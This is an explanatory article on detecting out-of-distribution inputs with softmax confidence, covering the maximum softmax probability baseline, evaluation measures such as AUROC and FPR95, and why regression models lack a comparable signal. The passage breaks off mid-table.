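# Softmax confidence as a sign of out-of-distribution inputs, and why regression models lack an equivalent

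## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector for it judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. A program that sorts animal photographs into cats, dogs and chickens will give one of those three answers for any image, even a chest X-ray, so anyone relying on the answer would want a warning when the image is unfamiliar. Classifiers, which choose among categories, provide a rough warning with almost no extra work, because they output a probability for each category and the largest of these tends to be lower on strange inputs. A model that outputs a single number, such as a price, gives users no comparable signal.

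### Classifiers and regression models

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) assigns "how much?" questions to regression and "which category?" questions to classification. Take the animal classifier first. Its early layers turn the pixels into a vector of activations, the final-layer features, and its last layer turns those features into one number per class, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and the three of them need not add up to anything in particular. To get probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit (so that all the results are positive) and divides each result by their sum. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

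$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for chicken. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is about 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. These add up to 1, so one class can gain probability only if the others lose it. The softmax keeps the order of the logits and depends only on the differences between them, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities.

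A regression model for house prices might take floor area, number of rooms and age as inputs. Its last layer computes one weighted sum instead of three, and that sum is the prediction, say 412,000 dollars. In its plain form, the model has no softmax and outputs only this number. The layer also doesn't keep the number within any bounds. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests predicting the logarithm of a price instead, partly because prices are never negative.

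The labels also differ. Class labels are nominal, so they have no order or magnitude, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains. A chicken is not more than a dog, or halfway between two other animals. Prices have both order and magnitude, so an error of 5,000 dollars is better than an error of 50,000. The training losses reflect this difference. A classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. For the photograph above, that is 0.17 if the animal is a cat and 2.17 if it is a dog. A regression model typically minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers. Both losses are computed only on training examples, so the models' outputs on an X-ray or a lighthouse are by-products of fitting cats and houses.

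### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this a strong assumption but says we could make no progress without something like it. An input from the training distribution is in-distribution, or "familiar" for short, and one from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), or "unfamiliar".

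A model that fails on unfamiliar inputs without any visible sign is a safety problem because nobody knows when to step in. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes classifiers that "fail silently", such as a diagnostic model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses on cases it should pass to a human. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver in a strange scene. The car can do this only if the scene has first been detected as strange.

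Strictly, whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on where it came from, which the input alone may not show. A very odd house can still belong to the training distribution, in a region where probability is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate OOD detection from outlier detection for this reason. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods, propose a stricter definition, under which a second distribution counts as OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet this definition if the training distribution consists of animal photographs. Houses from a slightly richer suburb would not meet it, since many of them could just as well have come from the original sample,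 and no detector could tell the two sources apart for those houses.

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a classifier's inputs can become unfamiliar. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to new classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that receives an airplane, so every available answer is wrong. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as in a blurry image of a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, with a bicycle as an example of an unknown category and night-time driving as an example of known categories under changed conditions.

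Regression models have no classes, so an input cannot be out-of-distribution by belonging to a new one. It can still be out-of-distribution because it differs from the training inputs or, unlike in classification, because its true answer is larger or smaller than any in the training data.

| Kind of shift | Animal classifier | House-price model |
|---|---|---|
| New class | An airplane | No counterpart |
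| Same task, changed inputs | A blurry dog, a cat at night | Houses far larger than any in the training data |
| Target outside the training range | No counterpart | A house that sells for more than any in the training data |

In regression, the closest equivalent to an input from a new class is one for which the predicted quantity has no meaning. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that rates how positive a film review is receiving a sentence about an unrelated subject. Formally, this is only a very large change in the inputs, but no number would be the right output.

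Papers on regression often use "out-of-distribution" for the case in the last row of the table. *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?* (2023) defines the training distribution as the range between the smallest and largest training targets, and extrapolation as prediction outside that range. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) notes that extrapolation in materials science can concern either the inputs (new kinds of material) or the predicted property. It studies the second, and its unfamiliar test set is the 5% of materials with the highest property values.

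A target can lie outside the training range even when the inputs lie within it. In the part of the benchmark *TabularMath* (2026) that builds on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, 96.2% of the test queries have a target above every training target when the training table has at most 128 rows. Yet on average 82.3% of the queries have all their main inputs within the training range, though an input can still be a new combination of ordinary values. A detector has to work before anyone knows the true target, so it can flag a house with forty rooms but has much less evidence for flagging an ordinary-looking house that sells for a record sum.

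Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether a detector should react to changed inputs at all. Yang and colleagues describe detecting new classes as the mainstream task and detecting covariate shift as controversial, because a classifier should generally recognize a blurry dog rather than reject it. They make an exception for uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious model should answer only on inputs from the training distribution. Detection for regression is almost entirely of the controversial kind, because regression has no new classes to find. A regression detector must decide when the inputs have changed enough to make the predicted number untrustworthy, and no labelling of the test data can settle that as clearly as the label "airplane" identifies an image from a new class.

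### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Explanations of why confidence should fall on unfamiliar inputs often distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data. For example, two houses with the same recorded floor area, rooms and age can sell for different prices, and some blurred photographs could show either a cat or a small dog. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels for every input. More examples of the same kind would not remove it, but recording another feature, such as the state of the roof, might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true label distribution, and relevant data would reduce it.

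More training data reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they are relevant. The usual textbook definition has this uncertainty shrinking as training data accumulate, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small counterexample. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and one hidden coin flip. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fresh flip unrelated to the hidden one. The label at input 1 is the hidden flip itself. Even a million training examples leave that label as uncertain as it was with none, but a single observation at input 1 settles it. In a noisy version where a small fraction η of the training examples does come from input 1, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. Unfamiliar inputs are like input 1, in that more images of cats and dogs will not teach a classifier about airplanes.

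In these terms, an OOD detector should measure epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, but the distinction is less clear in practice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms in different ways. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that the two cannot be separated exactly. It cites findings that estimators of aleatoric uncertainty flag unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimators of epistemic uncertainty do. A classifier's probabilities do not separate the two, since an output of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog is as consistent with a familiar but ambiguous photograph as with an unfamiliar one.

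### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. For a classifier, the simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the class probabilities, which was 0.844 in the example above. A high MSP indicates a familiar input, so the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. If a high score instead indicates an unfamiliar input, the detector flags inputs that score above it.

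If three familiar inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, a threshold of 0.65 raises no false alarms but misses the unfamiliar input at 0.90. A threshold high enough to catch that input also flags the familiar one at 0.70. Which mistake is worse depends on the use, so researchers comparing detectors want a measure that does not depend on one choice of threshold. Accuracy is also a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, a detector can score well by always guessing the larger group. For example, if 99% of inputs are familiar, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

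The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. The six scores above form nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The familiar inputs at 0.99 and 0.95 each score higher than all three unfamiliar ones, so those six pairs are in the right order. The familiar input at 0.70 scores higher than the unfamiliar ones at 0.60 and 0.50 but lower than the one at 0.90. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 89%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale on which 80% to 90% is "good" and anything higher is "excellent",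 though they call it debatable.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures a detector at a single threshold. When familiar inputs count as positive, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. Papers differ in which group they count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

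The AUROC is the same whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs count as positive, but FPR95 can differ greatly. For example, suppose a detector scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs below every familiar input and the other 10% above every familiar input. Its AUROC is 90%. Its FPR95 is 10% if familiar inputs are positive, but 100% if unfamiliar inputs are, because catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs requires a threshold above every familiar score, which flags all the familiar inputs too. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures across papers therefore needs to check which inputs each paper treats as positive.

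Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, in the first sense, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 5,000 of the familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs.

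None of this arithmetic requires the model to predict classes. One could compute an AUROC for a house-price model in the same way, given a score for how familiar each house is, but a plain regression model doesn't provide such a score.

An AUROC also applies only to the pair of datasets it was measured on, and the choice of unfamiliar dataset can affect the score as much as the choice of detector. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts images by their distance from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and finds that they range from subspecies of familiar animals to objects as distant as a gasket, with no obvious cutoff. Zhang and colleagues split their test sets into "near" and "far". For a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the near sets contain photographs of other objects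 and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet-1K they found no such division by content and grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means that those detectors did badly on the set.

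## How does thresholding the maximum softmax probability work, and what did the first tests find?

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP in 2016 as a simple baseline for later researchers to beat. It needs only an ordinary classifier and some familiar inputs that were not used in training, so it requires no retraining or unfamiliar inputs.

### The procedure

The first steps are to train the classifier as usual, run it on the held-out familiar inputs, and record the MSP of each. These inputs must be new to the classifier because networks typically give higher probabilities to their training examples, so using those examples would set the threshold too high.

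The user then decides what share of familiar inputs to accept, most often 95%, and sets the threshold at the score which that share reaches. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on how researchers evaluate detectors on ImageNet, gives the rule as accepting an input $x$ if

$$S(x) \ge \tau$$

where $S(x)$ is the score, here the MSP, and $\tau$ is the threshold. With 1,000 held-out inputs, $\tau$ lies just above the 50 lowest scores. From then on, the detector flags every new input whose MSP is below $\tau$, and the classifier's label stands for the rest. The classifier computes the MSP anyway, so the only extra work is one comparison per input.

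Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to know how well the MSP ranks inputs, so they reported the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve rather than choosing a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced a refinement of the baseline called ODIN, measured the baseline at the 95% threshold, where it looks much worse.

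### The first tests

For images, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one network on CIFAR-10, another on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and a third on MNIST (handwritten digits). They tested the two photograph classifiers on scenes from the SUN dataset, and the digit classifier on typeface characters from notMNIST and on random Gaussian noise.

They also tested text classifiers. One labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and its unfamiliar inputs were product reviews. Another labelled each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles with its part of speech, and its unfamiliar inputs were blog posts.

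| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | notMNIST characters | 85% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Newswire, word by word | Weblogs, word by word | 61% | 93% |

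All these AUROCs differ from chance with high statistical significance, but with thousands of test examples, even a small difference would. The 61% for weblogs is "poor" on the paper's rough scale. The paper attributes this result to the similarity in style between weblogs and newswire. The same tagger did better on tweets, at 80%. Results also varied when the unfamiliar inputs were held-out topics from the same collection. A classifier trained on 15 of 20 newsgroup topics reached only 75% on the other five, while two similar tests on Reuters news stories gave 92% and 95%.

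These figures come from small networks from 2016, and retraining can change them considerably. Liang and colleagues trained a digit classifier of the same design and measured 97.2% against notMNIST, up from the original 85%. Their classifier was also more accurate on digits, at 99.3% compared with 98.3%. However, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that a classifier's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. It compared 56 image classifiers with the same architecture but different training procedures, averaging over 21 detection methods.

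*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists later methods that train the classifier differently but still use the MSP to decide which inputs to flag as out-of-distribution.

### Ranking against absolute probability

The Gaussian noise result contains the main lesson of the 2016 paper. The digit classifier gave images of pure noise a mean MSP of 91%. Taken literally, this would mean that a typical noise image was 91% likely to be some particular digit, which is absurd. Yet the AUROC on the same noise was 90%, because real digits usually scored higher still. (The two numbers are close only by coincidence.)

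Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the inflated probabilities to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. Suppose that one of ten logits exceeds each of the other nine by $d$. The MSP is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-d}}$$

A lead of 2.2 gives an MSP of 0.50, and a lead of 4.4 gives 0.90. A classifier can therefore assign a high probability to a class with only a moderate lead, and it rarely produces a nearly uniform output, even for noise.

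An invented example shows how the ranking can still be useful. Of twenty held-out digits given to the classifier, eighteen score above 0.99, one scores 0.97, and one badly written digit scores 0.62. Five noise images score 0.99, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.79. Their mean is 0.91, the same as in the real experiment.

A threshold of 0.5 catches none of the five noise images. Someone might choose it because, if the MSP is read as a probability, a value below 0.5 means the classifier is more likely wrong than right. A threshold of 0.97, chosen to allow one false alarm among the 20 digits, catches four of the noise images. The digit has the higher MSP in 94 of the 100 possible pairs of a digit and a noise image, so the AUROC is 94%.

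With only two classes, a threshold of 0.5 can never flag anything, because the larger of two probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 0.5. The film-review classifier has two classes, and its mean MSP on product reviews was 62%, which is low only compared with its scores on film reviews. No single threshold works for every classifier, because a score of 0.9 would be high for the film-review classifier but slightly below the digit classifier's average for noise.

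The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Squaring every MSP, for example, would turn 0.9 into 0.81 but leave the ranking unchanged. A classifier's probabilities can therefore be poorly calibrated while the detector built on them works well.

However, the ranking can depend on digits far after the decimal point, which computers sometimes round away. In the ten-class example, a lead of 20 gives an MSP of about 0.99999998. The usual 32-bit format rounds this to exactly 1, as it does for a lead of 25, so the two inputs tie. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found this problem when they stored logits in 16-bit format to save disk space. They were using the MSP to separate correct from incorrect predictions. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for that task was 94.9% with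 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 69.3% with 16-bit. They recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit format or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

### Misclassified inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the MSP for error detection, which means predicting whether the classifier's label is wrong, as well as for OOD detection. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adds that work on error detection assumes test inputs from the training distribution, so unfamiliar inputs do not appear in it at all. The two kinds of detector should behave differently on some inputs to the animal classifier:

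| Input | Error detector | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept |
| Ambiguous but familiar photograph of a cat, labelled "dog" | Flag | Accept |
| Cat in unfamiliar night-time conditions, labelled "cat" | Accept | Flag, if changed conditions count |
| Airplane, labelled "dog" | Flag | Flag |

The baseline also detected errors well. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on film reviews. The probabilities were again misleading in absolute terms, since wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean MSP of 80%.

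One score serves both tasks because the MSP is high only when one logit clearly exceeds the others. An ambiguous photograph of a cat may have a low MSP because two classes fit it, and a photograph of an airplane may have one because no class does. A low MSP does not show which cause applies. This matters because a person can resolve the ambiguous photograph by choosing between "cat" and "dog", but both labels are wrong for the airplane. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) calls it surprising that softmax confidence does moderately well on unfamiliar inputs without any obvious mechanism for capturing epistemic uncertainty.

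Liang and colleagues measured how closely the two tasks overlap, using their refined version of the softmax score. At the threshold that accepts 80% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, the classifier labelled 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones. These figures imply that the lowest-scoring fifth of familiar images contains about three quarters of all the errors. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) used this overlap to calibrate detectors with misclassified familiar examples, so that no unfamiliar ones had to be collected.

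The overlap becomes a problem when familiar inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. Methods based on the logits, including the MSP, distinguished these ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A detector with a strict threshold would therefore reject many photographs that belong to the training distribution.

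The MSP can also miss unfamiliar inputs that don't disturb the classification much. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw this in their tests on speech. Their first system recognised sequences of speech sounds, and background noise more than doubled its errors. The MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98% for restaurant noise. In a second system, which classified short frames of sound, noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROC for restaurant noise was 68%. The systems differed in other ways too, but Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the poor detection to the small loss of accuracy.

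An extra network, called an abnormality module, improved detection in the second system. It learns to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones, partly from how well a decoder reconstructs the input. Across all the speech tests on that system, the average AUROC rose from 80% to 97%. So the original network's internal activations contained information about the noise that the MSP did not reflect. Unlike the plain baseline, the module needs an extra training stage with distorted examples.

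A method that detects errors well on familiar data may still detect OOD inputs poorly. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested classifiers of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Rejecting recordings with a low MSP improved accuracy on familiar data but did not effectively protect against recordings altered by resampling. Mixing in the altered recordings lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5%. A separate OOD detector restored it to 80.7%, though only by rejecting about half of the mixture. Conversely, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods with better OOD detection were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar images.

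The choice of task also affects how to score a detector. In an ordinary OOD test, the detector is supposed to accept every familiar input, so its score improves when it accepts familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues object that this contradicts the detector's usual purpose, which is to catch wrong predictions. They propose removing misclassified familiar inputs from tests on new classes.

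Hendrycks and Gimpel seem to have left misclassified images out of the familiar group in their 2016 tests. Their paper describes this group once as all the test examples and once as the correctly classified ones. But in the CIFAR-10 noise test, familiar images made up 49% of the total, which would fit 9,504 correctly classified images and 10,000 noise images. Misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so leaving them out raises the AUROC. The effect could be sizeable for CIFAR-100, where the classifier got one image in five wrong.

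### What the threshold does not guarantee

Setting the threshold on familiar data controls the rate of false alarms. If the user sets it to accept 95% of 1,000 held-out familiar inputs, the true acceptance rate for familiar inputs will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%, as long as they keep coming from the same distribution. The procedure does not control how many unfamiliar inputs pass, because that depends on their scores, which are unknown before they arrive.

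Liang and colleagues found that the share of out-of-distribution images accepted can vary widely for a single classifier at a single threshold. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the baseline accepted 12% of Gaussian noise images, 34% to 39% of images from several scene datasets, and 41% of shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects. The AUROC was 94% or higher in every case. A user who had tested the detector only on noise could therefore have underestimated how often it would miss other out-of-distribution images.

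A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss almost every out-of-distribution input. Another network, trained on CIFAR-100, had an AUROC of 84% against Gaussian noise, yet at the 95% threshold it accepted 99% of the noise images. For example, if every noise image scored exactly 0.60, while 84% of familiar images scored higher and 16% scored lower, the AUROC would be 84%. But a threshold that rejected only the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images would be below 0.60, so all the noise would pass. Rejecting the noise would require a threshold above 0.60, which would also reject 16% of familiar images.

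A threshold chosen using one sample of unfamiliar inputs may not be the best one for another, and relying on such a sample gives up the baseline's main convenience. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, for example, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) wanted to accept correctly classified images from a familiar set, CIFAR-100, and reject everything else. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that should have been accepted with the share of familiar images that were both accepted and correctly classified. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the best MSP threshold was 0.952. When they replaced those images with MNIST digits, the same threshold gave an F1 score of 24.4, while a threshold of 0.766 would have given 27.2.

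They also tried a separate score for each task, with one threshold on the MSP to catch errors and another on a dedicated OOD score. When they applied the thresholds from the first mixture to the second mixture, the F1 score was 26.0. The best thresholds for the second mixture would have given 31.9, so knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs to expect would have helped more than adding the second score did. Jaeger and colleagues remark that research often neglects the choice of threshold, although a detector cannot operate without one.

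## Why does softmax confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs at all, and when does it not?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs, because the cross-entropy loss is computed only on training examples. Yet softmax confidence often detects such inputs well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, collects published results with AUROCs from about 75% to 99%, well above chance. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. The paper attributes softmax confidence's success to two side effects of training, one in the weights of the last layer and the other in the features that reach it.

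### Lengths, angles and temperature

The last layer has one weight vector per class, with a weight for each final-layer feature. It also adds a constant to each logit, but these constants tend to be small, so the logit of class $i$ is roughly the dot product of its weight vector $w_i$ and the feature vector $h$. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

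$$z_i = w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_i$$

A class therefore gets a high logit when the features are strong and their pattern matches the class's weights. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart in a plane.

| Feature vector | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Length 6, pointing along class 1 | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |
| Length 2, pointing along class 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909 |
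| Length 6, turned 40° towards class 2 | 4.60, 1.04, −5.64 | 0.972 |
| Length 2, turned 40° towards class 2 | 1.53, 0.35, −1.88 | 0.747 |

Shortening the feature vector from length 6 to length 2 divides every logit by 3, as a temperature of 3 would. This flattens the probabilities, and Pearce and colleagues prove that shortening the vector lowers the MSP for any arrangement of the class weights. Turning the vector away from its class also lowers the MSP in this example, but that effect depends on where the other weight vectors point.

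### Evenly spread class weights

The three evenly spaced vectors in the example resemble what training produces. Cross-entropy is low when the feature vectors of each class form a tight cluster along that class's weight vector, far from the other clusters. Pearce and colleagues prove that the best arrangement gives all $K$ weight vectors the same length, with the same angle between every pair. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the classes are equally common and that their cluster centres are equally far from the origin.

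The angle follows from symmetry. If the vectors have length 1 and spread evenly in all directions, they add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

$$K + K(K-1)\cos\theta = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \cos\theta = \frac{-1}{K-1}$$

This gives angles of 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three and about 96 for ten. Pearce and colleagues found roughly this pattern in several trained networks. In networks with many classes, the weight vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

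Even spacing helps detection because the MSP is low near the decision boundaries, where the largest logits are equal. When the clusters are tight and evenly spaced, nearly all familiar inputs lie far from any boundary, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them flags a wide region between the clusters.

An uneven arrangement makes this region smaller and can even make the MSP rise as a feature vector turns away from its class. In an example from the paper, three weight vectors of length 1 point up, left and right. A feature vector of length 1 pointing right has an MSP of 0.665. Turning it about 26 degrees downwards raises the MSP to 0.700, because the upward class loses probability and there is no downward class to gain it.

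To test whether the layout of the class weights matters in practice, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three of the ten MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) as the unfamiliar set. They froze the class weights in various layouts and trained the rest of the network around them. In one other case, the class weights were learned too. Every layout reached about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but only the evenly spread layout and the learned one had a high AUROC. This is fairly direct evidence that the layout affects detection, though it comes from a very easy task with three runs per layout.

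### Weak and unusual features

Even spacing is no use if unfamiliar inputs land inside the clusters or beyond them. The second side effect explains why many land in between. A convolutional filter, the basic unit of these image networks, responds most strongly to a patch of the image that matches its own pattern, and training favours patterns that help to separate the classes. A lighthouse contains few of the patterns that distinguish cats from dogs, so the responses are weak and the feature vector is short. Any patterns that do appear will rarely occur in the combination typical of one class, so the vector tends to point between the weight vectors, as in the last row of the table. (In a regression network, the same weak features would simply produce a different number.)

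Pearce and colleagues tested this idea with random images. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a network on them. They then ran the network on $2^{27}$ random images of the same format, about 134 million out of $2^{81}$ possible ones. For each digit, the five images with the highest confidence were noisy but had features resembling the training digits. This supports the link between high confidence and digit-like patterns, though the evidence is a visual impression rather than a measured detection rate.

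Depth also seems to strengthen the effect. When Pearce and colleagues trained deeper networks on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other as the unfamiliar set, accuracy soon levelled off but the AUROC kept improving. This may be because filters in later layers cover more of the image, and an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain a large learned pattern than a small one.

Later measurements mostly agree. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, spread and maximum of most features are higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, across several architectures. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that unfamiliar inputs tend to have a lower top logit and higher remaining ones, which narrows the gap between them. Its theoretical analysis treats the features of an unfamiliar input as a blend of two familiar classes plus noise, much like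 the unusual combinations that Pearce and colleagues describe.

Feature length alone is a less dependable sign. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports feature lengths that violate the basic assumptions of detectors built on them, and suggests that such detectors may need specially trained networks. Short vectors can also cause errors in other kinds of score. In one of the paper's experiments, a detector measured each feature vector's distance from the familiar classes, and halving the length of the unfamiliar vectors made it accept all of them as familiar.

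If this account is right, a low MSP reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of unfamiliar ones. Dietterich and Guyer proposed this in 2022 as the "familiarity hypothesis", and experiments in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) are consistent with it. For a model trained on MNIST, handwritten characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise, as one would expect if the characters share more features with digits. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, shrunken photographs were harder to detect than cropped ones, which have lost their overall structure.

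The hypothesis also predicts that methods based on the softmax or the logits tend to fail when an input contains unexpected features as well as familiar ones, a weakness that *COSTARR* (2025) describes. For example, an animal with a cat's face and six legs might still get a high logit for "cat". *COSTARR* attributes this to the class weights, which suppress features that don't help to identify the class but may still show that the input is unusual.

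### When confidence stays high

The simplest failure is saturation, in which many scores round to exactly 1 and tie. Pearce and colleagues avoid this by dividing the logits by 10 before the softmax.

In extrapolation, an unfamiliar input gets even higher confidence than familiar ones. In the three-class example, a feature vector of length 9 along class 1 has an MSP of 0.999997, compared with 0.9998 for a familiar input at length 6. The softmax only compares the classes with one another, so an input can be far from all of them and still get high confidence. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that such an input may get a high probability even when it is only slightly off a decision boundary.

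Familiar inputs also have low confidence when they are ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), so low confidence doesn't always indicate an unfamiliar input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this with a training set that mixes ordinary MNIST digits with artificial images halfway between two digits. It scores inputs by the entropy of the softmax output, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. The AUROC for separating the familiar images from Fashion-MNIST was about 84%, while Pearce and colleagues measured about 94% when the familiar set contained only ordinary digits.

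*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* concludes that softmax entropy cannot capture epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues reply that 84% is still well above chance, and that most benchmarks contain little ambiguity. The second point is weaker for ImageNet, where Li and colleagues found many ambiguous photographs.

The last failure, feature overlap, is the hardest to repair. A network can map a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same feature vector, and any score computed from that vector will then be the same for both. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and it consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' features, because training hadn't required the network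 to separate the two. A detector that measured distance from the training features had an AUROC of 54%.

### How much each failure costs

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each failure worsens detection by comparing scores on the same networks. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They scored each input by the MSP, the entropy, and its density under a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the final-layer features of the training data. Unlike the entropy, this density is low for any feature vector outside the familiar clusters, including one that extrapolates beyond them.

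They attribute the gap between the entropy and the density score to extrapolation and aleatoric uncertainty together, and the gap between the density score and 100% to overlap. The table gives AUROCs in per cent and losses in percentage points. Saturation did not reduce the AUROC in this experiment.

| Familiar dataset | MSP | Entropy | Density | Lost to extrapolation and aleatoric uncertainty | Lost to overlap |
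|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
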